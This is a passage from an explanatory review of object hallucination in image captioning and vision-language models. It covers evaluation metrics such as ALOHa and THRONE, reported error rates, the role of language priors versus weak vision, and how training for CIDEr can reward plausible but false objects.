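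However, OpenCHAIR's ground truth for each image is only one sentence, and the image generator adds things that the sentence doesn't mention. If a captioning model correctly describes one of them, OpenCHAIR may count it as false. Rohrbach and colleagues added object labels to the reference captions because of this same problem. The images are also synthetic, so the benchmark complements tests on real photographs but doesn't replace them.

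### ALOHa: degrees of similarity

CHAIR penalizes all wrong objects equally, so if a picture shows a dog, "wolf" would count as the same error as "potato". Petryk and colleagues designed ALOHa to give partial credit for near misses and to work on real photographs without a fixed list of objects.

GPT-3.5, a language model, first extracts the visible objects from the caption and the reference captions. An object detector adds the objects it finds in the image to the reference objects. A second model then turns each object phrase into a vector, giving similar vectors to phrases with similar meanings. The program pairs the caption's objects one to one with the reference objects, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity. Each object in the caption gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it matches its paired reference object. The caption gets the lowest of these scores, so that correct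 objects do not offset a false one.

Petryk and colleagues tested ALOHa on 400 captions in which experts had marked the errors. For captions with an error, it picked out a hallucinated object 20.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for CHAIR. Both figures are low partly because the experts also marked wrong verbs and relations, which neither metric covers.

Whether CHAIR or ALOHa did better depended on the test. On a set of MSCOCO captions in which one object had been replaced by a similar one, such as a car for a bus, CHAIR found the false object 79% of the time and ALOHa 40%. All of the replacements came from CHAIR's own categories, which is the best case for matching words against a list. On a similar test built from NoCaps, with objects beyond those categories, CHAIR found 14% of the false objects and ALOHa 45%.

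Scoring objects by similarity can also hide an error. In one example, ALOHa gave a high score to a false "electric guitar" because the reference captions mentioned an acoustic one. ALOHa's results may be hard to reproduce, since the company behind its language model can change or withdraw the model.

### THRONE: reading the whole description

Kaul and colleagues kept CHAIR's 80 categories but replaced its word matching. Their metric, THRONE, is for long descriptions, where the same word can appear in many contexts. In one of their examples, a model described a fruit stall as inviting for shoppers. CHAIR counted the shoppers as people in the picture, though the description did not say any were there.

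For each of 5,000 photographs, THRONE gives the captioning model the prompt "Describe this image in detail." A separate language model then reads the description, without the photograph, and answers whether it implies that the image contains a person, a banana, and so on through all 80 categories. To reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes, THRONE uses three sizes of the language model FLAN-T5 and three wordings of the question, and keeps an answer only if all nine combinations agree. For most of the captioning models tested, this rule discarded 2% to 4% of the answers.

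THRONE reports both precision, the share of asserted objects that are really there, and recall. It combines them into a single score, F₀.₅, that gives precision more weight:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

A model with 80% precision and 50% recall scores 0.71, while one with 50% precision and 80% recall scores 0.54, even though precision and recall average 65% in both cases. A model that names almost no objects cannot get a high score, because its recall would be close to zero.

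The researchers checked 165 descriptions by hand to compare THRONE with CHAIR. They estimated that THRONE made the wrong judgment 4.3% of the time and CHAIR 8.8%. When THRONE reported an object, it was right 96% of the time, against 91% for CHAIR. Many of THRONE's errors came from differing definitions. For instance, MSCOCO labels computer monitors as TVs, but language models usually don't.

This check also helps distinguish misnamed objects from invented ones. Of 71 false objects that the researchers examined, 69 were inventions, and only 2 were plausible confusions with something similar in the picture, such as a squash racket called a tennis racket. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the false objects that vision-language models name do not come from mistaking one thing for another.

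None of these metrics has replaced CHAIR. According to *From Pixels to Prompts*, no single measure has become standard, and researchers usually report CHAIR with polling results and other tests. THRONE's mistakes on NAME-Bench also showed that using language models does not settle what counts as an assertion.

### Hallucination rates since 2018

Larger models and more training data did not eliminate the error in short captions. In 2022, Dai and colleagues tested models pretrained on millions of pictures and texts from the web. On the standard MSCOCO test, 8.1% to 13.5% of their captions contained a false object, about the same range as in 2018. On unfamiliar kinds of object from NoCaps, the range was 10.2% to 32.1%.

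*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) compared short and long captions from two vision-language models, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl, and found more hallucination in the long ones.

The clearest recent comparison comes from NAME-Bench. Hsu and colleagues had five models describe 2,000 random MSCOCO photographs each, and set aside mentions that did not assert that the object was there. Of the remaining mentions, 28.2% were false for LLaVA-1.5. For the four newer models, the rates were:

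| Model | False share of asserted mentions |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 5.7% |

These figures are not comparable with the CHAIRi scores of 2018. Hsu and colleagues identified the objects in each image from the labels alone, without the reference captions, so some correct mentions count as false. They also stopped each description at 128 tokens, which cuts off the later text, where errors tend to occur. The method makes a large difference for LLaVA-1.5. Its CHAIRi was 14.0% in Wang and Lai's test, but Kaul and colleagues, who used only the labels, as Hsu and colleagues did, found in 2024 that about 32% of the objects it asserted were false. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by contrast, NAME-Bench's 6.6% is close to Wang and Lai's 7.6%. In both tests, the newer models made fewer errors per mention than LLaVA-1.5.

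All of these are fairly small open models. The best evidence for a leading commercial model comes from *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote long captions for 1,000 images and professional annotators corrected every factual error. The captions for 200 ordinary photographs averaged 148 words, and 26% of them contained at least one error. The share was 41% for charts, 68% for screenshots of software, 88% for film frames and 90% for posters.

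These rates cover every kind of mistake, including wrong colours, misread text and wrong positions. In the ordinary photographs, the most common errors concerned an object's colour or category, so fewer than 26% of those captions probably contained an invented object. However, the researchers chose images because they were likely to cause errors. The rates cannot be compared directly with a CHAIRs score, but they show that a much stronger model still makes mistakes in a substantial share of long captions.

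Rates can be far higher for specialised images. *HalluCXR* (2026) used a program to search descriptions of chest X-rays for false findings, taking account of negations. The paper reported hallucination rates of 71.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 71.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are for medical findings, so they are little guide to how often models hallucinate everyday objects such as benches and dining tables.

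Human checking is expensive, and automatic checks are not yet a good substitute for it on long captions. When Wang and colleagues asked other models to mark the errors in Gemini's captions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.07 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.12, on a scale where 1 means marking every wrong word and no others. Both scored much higher, 0.45 and 0.66, on errors the researchers had planted. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams built systems to mark false passages in answers about images and identify which were inventions. Across four languages, the overlap between the passages marked by the best systems and those marked by people averaged 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match.

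## How expectations from language put absent objects into captions

The objects that captioning models invent follow patterns. In the captions Rohrbach and colleagues examined, furniture accounted for 20% to 50% of the false objects, depending on the model, and the dining table was the most common false object for all but one model. False tables often followed the words "sitting" or "top", as in "A pile of luggage sitting on top of a table". "Kitchen" often came before a false sink, and "laying" before a false bed.

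Most researchers think object hallucinations occur because the text makes an object likely and the image does too little to correct the model's guess. Others attribute them more to the image encoder.

### The language prior

The language prior is the probability that a model gives to a word from the surrounding text alone:

P(word | words so far)

The decoder uses P(word | image, words so far), the probability of a word given both the image and the preceding words. If this equals P(word | words so far), the probability given the preceding words alone, the image made no difference to that word.

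Visual misclassification is a different kind of error, in which the image features themselves point to the wrong object. A model could mistake a dog for a cat this way even if the text gave no hint of either animal.

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update a prior with evidence from the image. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds given text and image = odds given text × strength of the image evidence

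The strength of an image as evidence for a word in its caption is how probable the image is if the word is right, divided by how probable the image is if the word is wrong.

Suppose that the text of the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a" alone gives "fork" a 40% probability of coming next, or odds of 40 to 60. Suppose also that the image is four times as probable if the next word is a word other than "fork". The odds then fall to 10 to 60, a probability of 10/70, or about 14%. The table compares this result with two ways of going wrong, using the same invented prior.

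| What the model gets from the image | Odds multiplied by | Probability of "fork" |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of 4 to 1 against a fork | 1/4 | 14% |
| No evidence | 1 | 40% |
| Misleading evidence of 4 to 1 for a fork | 4 | 73% |

If no other word has a prior above 25%, greedy decoding chooses "fork" in the last two cases. In the first case, it chooses another word. The probability of "carrot", for example, would rise from 25% to about 36% if the evidence did not distinguish between the alternatives to "fork".

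All three cases start from the same prior. The model in the second row goes wrong because it fails to update that prior, not because it has one.

A prior is also useful when the image is unclear. If a blurred metal object beside the plate favors a fork by 2 to 1, the probability of a fork rises from a prior of 40% to 57%. Evidence of the same strength for a flute raises its probability only from 0.1% to 0.2%. The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that suppressing a language prior can remove a useful inference when the image is ambiguous.

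A neural network produces a single probability for each word, rather than calculating a prior and then updating it in a separate step. When a caption mentions a fork that isn't in the image, the encoder may have lost the visual evidence, the decoder may have given it too little weight, or the image features may have been misleading. The error looks the same in each case, so only experiments can identify the cause.

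### The 2018 experiments

Rohrbach and colleagues suspected two main causes of object hallucination, visual misclassification and over-reliance on the language prior. To compare them, they checked captioning errors against the predictions of two other models, one given only the image and one given only the text.

The model with no text was a classifier that used the same visual features as the captioning model to assign a probability to each MSCOCO category. The image consistency score is the probability it assigned to each object mentioned in a caption, averaged over those objects. The model with no image was a recurrent language model, trained on MSCOCO captions, that predicted each word from the ones before it. The language consistency score is 1 divided by the object word's rank in that model's predictions, so a word ranked first scores 1 and a word ranked fourth scores 0.25.

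"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" gives an example in which the captioning model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The classifier's leading predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model's were fork, spoon and bowl. The error therefore matched the language model's predictions rather than the classifier's.

They then took the TopDown model apart. Each version in the table lacks the parts removed in the rows above it as well.

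| Version of TopDown | CIDEr | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 103.4 | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| Plain average over the image instead of attention | 99.7 | 14.2% | 9.5% |
| No spatial features | 81.3 | 25.7% | 17.8% |
| One recurrent layer instead of two | 80.2 | 25.7% | 18.2% |
| Image supplied only at the start | 85.1 | 23.6% | 15.8% |

The complete model scored 8.4% on CHAIRs in the main comparison, so these figures are best compared only with each other. The more false objects a version named, the more its errors tended to agree with the language model rather than the image classifier.

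By far the largest increase, from 14.2% to 25.7%, came with the removal of the spatial features. Before this step, the network received features for each part of the image and learned its own way of representing them. Afterwards, it received only an average that another network had already computed. The change weakened the model's vision without strengthening its language prior, yet its errors became more like the language model's. This is expected from the Bayes example, because a prior counts for more when there is less evidence.

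Removing attention itself had a much smaller effect. Giving the model the image only once, at the start, slightly reduced hallucination, perhaps because models without spatial features overfit when they receive the image at every step. Vinyals and colleagues had seen similar overfitting with *Show and Tell*.

Results from the test with unfamiliar pairs of objects also fit this account. Most models hallucinated more on this test, and image consistency fell while language consistency stayed about the same. Neural Baby Talk appeared to improve, but its object detector had been trained on some of the test images.

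Early in training, the simplest model, which had no attention mechanism, made errors that agreed more with the language model. By the end, its errors agreed more with the image classifier. Rohrbach and colleagues conclude that captioning models learn to write fluent sentences before they learn to use the image.

### What happens after a false word

Hallucinated objects tended to appear late in the sentence, on average at the sixth word of nine. By then the decoder has more earlier words to draw on, and those words may have triggered the error.

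Hallucinating an object also affects the rest of the caption. Rohrbach and colleagues ran TopDown twice with greedy decoding, once normally and once with the model blocked from naming any MSCOCO object that was not in the image. The two captions were identical up to the first hallucinated object. After it, the words differed 47.3% of the time. For example, mentioning an absent cat could lead the model to mention an absent chair, and an absent dog could lead to an absent frisbee. Not every difference is a further error, since a sentence about a cat continues differently from one about a blanket.

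This experiment changed a word and observed the result, so it is good evidence that false words influence later ones, but it does not show where the first false word came from. For that, the study relies on the consistency scores, which are correlations. High language consistency means a model without the image would have predicted the same word, but the captioning model may have chosen it for another reason.

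The scores also overlap. A classifier trained on photographs of kitchens can learn to predict a sink from the look of the room, so an error that matches the classifier's prediction may still come from an expectation about which things occur together. Rohrbach and colleagues found, for instance, that models tended to add a laptop when there was a cat in the picture. The models could have learned that association from captions, photographs, or both. To separate the causes, researchers would have to change the text while keeping the image fixed, or vice versa.

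### Co-occurrence, uncertainty and position

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Zhou, Cui and colleagues looked for similar patterns in longer captions by MiniGPT-4, an early vision-language model. They linked mentions of absent objects to three factors, which they later used in LURE, a program that corrects captions.

The first factor is co-occurrence. For any two objects, Zhou and colleagues divided the number of descriptions that mention both by the number that mention the first plus the number that mention the second. If 150 descriptions mention a fork, 50 mention broccoli and 40 mention both, the result is 40/200, or 0.2. The maximum is 0.5, for two objects that are always mentioned together. A caption's score is the sum of these values for every pair of a hallucinated object and another object in the caption. Captions with hallucinations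 tended to score higher across a set of captions for 5,000 photographs.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Under the published formula, a caption with no false objects always scores zero, and one with many scores high partly because there are more pairs to add up. A fairer test would measure whether false objects are more strongly associated with the rest of the caption than real ones are.

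The evidence on uncertainty and position comes from captions of 200 photographs in which people had marked the false objects. Uncertainty here is the negative logarithm of the object word's probability, the same quantity used in the cross-entropy loss. Most of the false objects had high uncertainty.

Sampling improbable words explains only some of the errors. When Zhou and colleagues switched MiniGPT-4 to greedy decoding, its CHAIRs score fell only from 26.8% to 25.1%, while mPLUG-Owl's fell much further, from 71.2% to 55.1%.

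False objects also came disproportionately near the end of the descriptions, which Zhou and colleagues put down to the snowball effect.

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), Zheng, Qian and colleagues tested whether length itself causes hallucinations. They used 500 MSCOCO photographs and three vision-language models, including MiniGPT-4. In one experiment, they cropped each photograph to about a third of its area. In another, they put two sentences describing the picture into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made false objects appear earlier in the response.

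Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models run out of things they can recognise but keep describing, adding objects that suit the context. The cropping experiment is stronger evidence than adding sentences to the prompt, because cropping doesn't give the model more text to process before it starts writing. Adding sentences does, so length could still play a part in that result.

They also gave the models five different prompts for each photograph. On average, about 30% of the false objects appeared in only one response. The rest recurred in at least two, even though the wording of the prompt and the preceding text had changed. The errors therefore depend on the particular picture as well as on the sentence. For example, a picture of a dinner table can suggest a fork even if none is visible.

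### Can a model answer correctly and still write the wrong word?

If a language prior overrides the image, a model should sometimes answer questions about a picture correctly and still describe it wrongly. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* by having models fill in a blank in a caption. For example, the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach" goes with a photograph of women playing soccer while some men play volleyball. A model that relies on the text may write "volleyball".

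Fang and colleagues divided the task into four stages, and tested the first three with yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the correct activity in the image? ("Is soccer being played in the image?")
2. Who is doing what? ("Are the women playing soccer?" and "Are the men playing volleyball?")
3. Can the model reject the false alternative? ("Are the women playing volleyball?" and "Are the men playing soccer?")
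4. Does it fill the blank correctly?

The researchers selected captions for which the model chose a wrong word without the image. If the model kept that word after receiving the image, they called the case biased. The table shows how often models passed the first three stages in biased cases. For comparison, the last column gives the third-stage result when the image led the model to correct the word.

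| Model | Activity | Who does what | Rejects the false alternative | Same, when the image corrected the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.9% | 87.5% | 16.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.1% | 74.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 86.4% | 88.6% | 25.0% | 52.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 83.8% | 83.8% | 29.7% | 61.1% |

Even when the models filled the blank from the prior, they mostly identified the right activity when asked directly, but they usually accepted the false alternative too. A model that accepts both soccer and volleyball as what the women are playing has not fully recognized what the picture shows.

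A model that tends to say "yes" would also produce much the same pattern, because the correct answer is "yes" throughout the first two stages and "no" throughout the third. But this tendency alone would not explain why the models did so much better at the third stage when the image had led them to correct their word.

Expectations from language clearly overrode correct answers in only a few cases. When a model answered all the questions correctly, it also filled the blank correctly at least about 90% of the time. Accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower when the text alone made the wrong word at least 99 times as probable as the right one.

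To test the effect of the prior more directly, Fang and colleagues reworded captions without changing the scene they described. For instance, in a caption about a woman with a mushroom, they changed "is holding up to her" to "is holding in front of her". Such changes could alter the word the model chose, although its answers to the questions stayed correct. They kept only examples that met their conditions, so the test shows that the effect exists but not how common it is. They also acknowledge that rewording affects other things besides the prior.

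The study is indirect evidence about invented objects, because it concerns which activity belongs to which people, and both sports do appear in the beach photograph. The models were also fairly small, and Fang and colleagues report that larger ones more often used the image to correct a misleading expectation.

### Images that contradict expectations

Other researchers keep the question fixed and change the image. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) introduces a benchmark of original and altered images that covers several things, including the presence of objects. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 pictures of everyday things in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. It studies cases in which a model answers correctly both when asked for the colour in the picture and when asked for the object's usual colour. In those cases the model has access to both facts, and the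 wording of the question determines which one it gives.

Models do not always separate priors from visual evidence so well. In *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, Chen, Hu and Luo (2026) used 300 pairs of images, such as a dog with one head and a dog with two. They asked the same question about both images in a pair, such as "How many heads does the dog have?" To estimate the prior, they removed the image and recorded which answer the model preferred.

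In tests of Qwen3-VL-32B and LLaVA-1.6-34B, a wrong answer about an unusual image tended to be the one the model was most likely to give without any image, especially for questions about counts and relations. The multiple-choice results are more informative because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, while random errors on a question with four options would match a mistaken no-image answer only about a third of the time.

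Chen and colleagues also show why subtracting the prior from every answer is not a complete solution. It can correct errors about two-headed dogs, but it can also introduce errors when the subject is ordinary, as in most real photographs, and the expected answer is right.

### Is weak vision the main cause?

Xu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) that researchers have neglected errors that begin in the image encoder. Their evidence comes mostly from polling, in which a model answers yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in the image. They reason that with so little text, the answer should depend more on vision.

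In the strongest experiment, changing the visual input of LLaVA-1.5 changed its accuracy on POPE, a widely used polling benchmark. Adding noise, reducing the resolution or using a weaker encoder lowered accuracy from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%. A stronger encoder raised it to 86.4%.

Better vision reduces errors, but the stronger encoder only cut the error rate from 15.8% to 13.6%, leaving about six-sevenths of the errors. An even better encoder might remove more. Captions also got worse when the images were noisy or low-resolution, but that would happen whatever caused the original errors.

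Other work gives reasons to expect visual weaknesses. *Semantic Similarity is a Spurious Measure of Comic Understanding* (2026) cites earlier findings that the training of CLIP, a common type of image encoder, does not teach it to tell similar images apart by fine details. *Watch Closely* (2025) adds that encoders may struggle with objects that take up little of the picture. It also argues that visual weaknesses and language expectations are hard to separate as causes, because a visual error can lead the language model into further errors.

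In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) attribute LLaVA-1.5's errors on polling questions mainly to its language decoder, the opposite conclusion from Xu and colleagues. They tested the image encoder alone on questions the model had answered wrongly, measuring how well the image matched the phrase "A photo of a" followed by the object's name. The encoder gave the right answer 83% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because answering "yes" every time would have scored about 82%. The precision and recall that Ren and colleagues report imply that about 82% of the questions concerned objects that were in the picture. For absent objects, the encoder was right only about 15% of the time. The test suggests that the decoder overlooks objects the encoder has detected, but it provides almost no evidence that the encoder can tell when an object is absent.

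Ren and colleagues also compared the model's output probabilities with and without the image, using a measure that is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The difference averaged 0.46 when the model answered wrongly and 1.20 when it answered correctly, so the wrong answers were closer to what the model would have said without the image.

This fits the second row of the fork example, in which the probability stays at 40%. The result shows that the model relied on its prior in place of visual evidence, but not whether the encoder failed to extract that evidence or the decoder didn't use it.

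Language priors seem to matter more in captions than in short answers. Xu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 to represent objects in images more accurately. Its accuracy on the hardest POPE questions rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, but the share of its captions that mentioned an absent object (CHAIRs) barely changed, from 50.8% to 49.4%. They accept that language priors have more influence on long text. This is one training method on one older model, but it suggests that gains on POPE can be a poor predictor of gains in captioning.

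### Varying the text and the image separately

In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both influences on the same pictures. They generated 124 scenes that each contained an object unusual for the setting, edited out an object typical of it, and asked models whether each of the two objects was present.

To vary the prior, the researchers put a claim before the question, worded with one of three levels of confidence: "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain" that there is no such object in the image. When the question was about the missing object, the claim encouraged a false "yes" instead. To vary the visual evidence, they showed the unusual object in the full scene, in a smaller area around it, and in a close crop.

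The table gives the two summary scores for some of the models. The perception score is 100 minus the percentage of cases in which the model denied that the unusual object was present in the two closer views, when given no misleading claim. The resistance score is higher the less often the model made errors about either object in the full scene, averaged over misleading claims of different strengths.

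| Model | Perception | Resistance to the prior |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |

The models differed much more in resistance than in perception. GPT-5.2 was 6 points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on perception but 28 points ahead on resistance. In a further test with InternVL2.5 models, text and vision each had a separate effect. Stronger claims increased false denials at every level of visual evidence, and closer views reduced them at every strength of claim.

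However, the "prior" in this benchmark is a statement by the user. A model that agrees with a user who says "I am certain" may be deferring to the user rather than expecting a fork next to broccoli. The closer views also tested only objects that were present, so they show how weak vision leads models to omit objects, but not how it leads them to invent objects.

The main cause may also differ from one model to another. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, altered classic visual illusions so that the well-known answer was no longer correct. Many models still gave that answer, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5 seemed to answer from memory despite the image, Claude Opus 4.1 showed competition between memory and the image, and the Qwen models seemed limited by their vision. Larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

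## Why training can reward the plausible caption

Language priors help explain which false objects turn up in captions, but not why training leaves them there. Training is supposed to correct a model's errors. One common explanation is that it favours captions that sound right over captions that are right. The argument has five steps:

1. Training makes a captioning model's output match what people wrote about similar pictures.
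2. The measure of that match barely separates a false object from a harmless difference in wording.
3. Naming an object that is likely to be in the picture therefore raises the score on average, even if it is sometimes wrong.
4. Leaving the object out earns nothing.
5. Training therefore produces a model that asserts likely objects, whether or not the image shows them.

The evidence that training can reward the plausible caption is fairly good when training optimizes a score directly, as self-critical training does. It is weaker for cross-entropy training, which normally comes first.

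### When a guess pays off

Suppose that naming an object gains g points if the object is in the picture and costs c points if it is not, and that leaving it out scores zero. If the object has a probability p of being there, naming it earns on average

p × g − (1 − p) × c

This is positive when p is greater than c/(c + g), which is therefore the threshold for naming the object. For example, the model might assign a 95% chance that a picture contains a cup, 70% that it contains a chair and 30% that it contains a spoon.

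| Cost of a false object | Threshold | Objects worth naming | Expected share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (c = 0) | 0 | cup, chair, spoon | 35% |
| Same as the gain (c = g) | 50% | cup, chair | 17.5% |
| Nine times the gain (c = 9g) | 90% | cup | 5% |

The model has the same information in every row. Only the scoring differs.

Captioning scores have no explicit c and g, but a simplified version of CIDEr gives an idea of their size. This version counts only single words, weights them equally, and compares the caption with one reference caption. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(words in the caption × words in the reference). A caption of six different words that shares four of them with a nine-word reference scores 4/√54, or 0.544. Adding a seventh word raises the score to 5/√63, or 0.630, if the reference contains that word, and lowers it to 4/√63, or 0.504,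 if it does not. A match gains 0.086 (g) and a miss loses 0.040 (c), so adding the word raises the expected score if it has more than a 32% chance of matching. Even if all six of the first words had matched, the threshold would be only 48%.

The real CIDEr gives rare words more weight and also counts sequences of several words, so its threshold varies from caption to caption. A longer phrase can earn points even when its noun is wrong, as when "sitting on a bench" matches a reference on "sitting on a". Leaving the phrase out can also lower the score, since the version of CIDEr used for MSCOCO penalises captions whose length differs from that of the references.

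In this calculation, p is the chance that a person mentioned the object, which differs from the chance that the object is there. The score therefore favours whatever people usually mention in such a scene.

### How little a false object lowers the score

For three models, Rohrbach and colleagues calculated the correlation between a caption's standard scores and the absence of false objects. One model, FC, receives the image only once, at the start, while the other two, Att2In and TopDown, use attention.

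| Score | FC | Att2In | TopDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 0.318 | 0.284 | 0.215 |
| CIDEr | 0.258 | 0.228 | 0.185 |
| METEOR | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.168 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common, which here is between 3% and 10%. The scores are therefore weak predictors of whether a particular caption contains a false object. The risk at a given score also differs between models. Among captions with SPICE scores between 10 and 20, fewer of TopDown's contained false objects than FC's.

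However, a correlation does not measure how much a false object lowers a caption's score. Captions gain and lose points for many other reasons, and a difficult picture can both lower the score and lead to a false object. Changing the caption while keeping the picture and the model the same is more informative. Rohrbach and colleagues made this possible by blocking a version of TopDown from naming absent objects.

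For one photograph, the ordinary model wrote "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room", though there was no cat. The blocked model wrote "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it." CIDEr, multiplied by 100, was 69.7 for the false caption and 52.5 for the correct one. For a second photograph, the ordinary model called an animal a cat and scored 37.0, while the blocked model called it "a black and white animal" and scored 17.4. Part of that gap is justified, because the false caption also mentioned a frisbee that was in the photograph. The blocked model's captions scored higher on METEOR for both photographs and on SPICE for the first. Because these two examples were chosen, they show that removing a false object can lower CIDEr, but not how often it does.

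### Training for CIDEr

If CIDEr rewards captions for naming likely objects, training a model to raise its CIDEr score should make it name more objects that aren't in the image. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five models before and after self-critical training. One of them, LRCN, receives the image at every step but has no attention. Another, TopDown-BB, is a version of TopDown that attends to regions proposed by an object detector.

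| Model | CIDEr, cross-entropy | CIDEr, self-critical | CHAIRs, cross-entropy | CHAIRs, self-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

With cross-entropy training alone, the models with higher CIDEr scores named fewer false objects, presumably because better vision improves both. Training for CIDEr then raised the score and the hallucination rate of all three models with attention. TopDown changed most, and the share of its object mentions that were false also rose, from 6.1% to 8.8%, so it was not just naming more objects with the same accuracy.

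The FC model improved on both measures, and the threshold rule may explain why. CIDEr penalises wrong nouns, so training for it should discourage guesses below the threshold as well as encourage those above it. A model with poor vision may start with many bad guesses that this training can reduce.

The results also depend on the decoding method. The figures in the table come from beam search. With greedy decoding, the self-critical version of Att2In had a CHAIRs of 10.8% instead of 12.2%, while models trained only with cross-entropy hallucinated more. If both versions of Att2In had used greedy decoding, the self-critical one would therefore have hallucinated slightly less. Its extra false objects appeared only with beam search, which searches more widely for captions with a higher probability under the model.

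Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison with their larger, pretrained models. On MSCOCO, self-critical training made little difference. CHAIRs rose from 10.0% to 10.9% for VinVL Base and fell from 8.9% to 8.1% for OFA Large. But on unfamiliar kinds of object from NoCaps, CHAIRs rose from 21.2% to 32.1% for VinVL Base and from 10.2% to 12.4% for OFA Large, while CIDEr improved in both cases. In one example, OFA described a dresser "with a bunch of drawers on it" before self-critical training and "with a mirror on top of it" afterwards, though there was no mirror. Dressers often have mirrors, so the guess is a good one, and the extra detail would have increased the reward on many training pictures. Guesses learned on familiar pictures seem to fail more often on unfamiliar ones.

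Adversarial training had the opposite effect. In this method, a second network learns to distinguish the model's captions from human ones, and the captioning model learns to write captions that the second network classifies as human. Rohrbach and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered one model's CIDEr from 100.4 to 79.3, although people had judged the captions comparable in quality. It also lowered CHAIRs from 10.7% to 8.2%. Their explanation is that people rarely invent objects, so a false object helps the second network identify a caption as machine-written.

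The comparison covers only one model and does not include how many real objects the captions mentioned. Still, it suggests that imitating people is not in itself the problem. Both methods train the model to produce human-like captions, but CIDEr rewards wording that several people share, and a caption with such wording can still be false.

### Matching captions and writing them

Dai and colleagues also examined the effect of adding different kinds of pretraining before a model trains on MSCOCO captions. They used the same architecture throughout. One kind of pretraining teaches the model to match images with their captions. Another trains it to write captions for images from either Conceptual Captions, which has three million images, or Visual Genome.

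| Added pretraining | CIDEr on MSCOCO | CHAIRs on MSCOCO | CHAIRs on unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120.7 | 11.6% | 33.5% |
| Matching whole images with captions | 120.5 | 11.7% | 33.8% |
| Matching image patches with words | 121.2 | 11.3% | 32.9% |
| Writing captions, Conceptual Captions | 122.3 | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Writing captions, Visual Genome | 120.3 | 9.8% | 13.9% |

Dai and colleagues found that training a model to match captions to images hardly helped it avoid false objects. They suspect that the task teaches the model about the image as a whole, without linking individual words to parts of it. A model can usually match a caption about a kitchen to a kitchen photograph without checking for a sink. Using deliberately similar captions as wrong answers made no real difference either.

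Training the model to write captions helped much more, especially with unfamiliar objects, and the kind of caption mattered. Each Visual Genome caption briefly describes one part of a picture, as in "Long silver dock in water." After training on these captions, the model named slightly fewer objects and hallucinated fewer. Its CIDEr score on MSCOCO stayed almost the same, which is further evidence that the score does not reflect this kind of improvement.

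### Text that says more than the image shows

Matching what people wrote produces true captions only if the writing is about what the model can see. Some training text goes further.

In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) examined the detailed captions used to train the LLaVA models. A language model typically writes such captions by combining several human annotations, or the output of other vision systems, into a long paragraph. The details may all be correct, but some describe objects too small or unclear for the captioning model to make out. The model can match those details only by guessing from the context.

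Long captions also teach the model to keep writing after it has described everything it can detect in the image. A captioning model ends its text by choosing a special end token, which has a probability at every step. Cross-entropy training lowers that probability wherever the training caption continues.

Yue and colleagues first tested what affects whether LLaVA-1.5 stops writing. Adding noise to the picture made the model more likely to stop. Attaching a second picture or hiding part of the text it had already written made it less likely to stop. The probability of stopping therefore seems to depend partly on how much of the visible content the caption has covered.

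They then trained the model further on its original data, but left the end token out of the loss at positions where the caption continued. The original loss had pushed down the end token's probability there, so it penalised the model for stopping rather than merely not rewarding it. After the change, CHAIRs fell from 50.0% to 36.8% and CHAIRi from 15.4% to 11.3%. The captions became about a quarter shorter, but the share of real objects they mentioned fell only from 77.1% to 74.3%. False objects tend to come late in a caption, so shorter captions would have had fewer of them anyway. That fits the explanation, since the text the model no longer wrote contained relatively many false objects.

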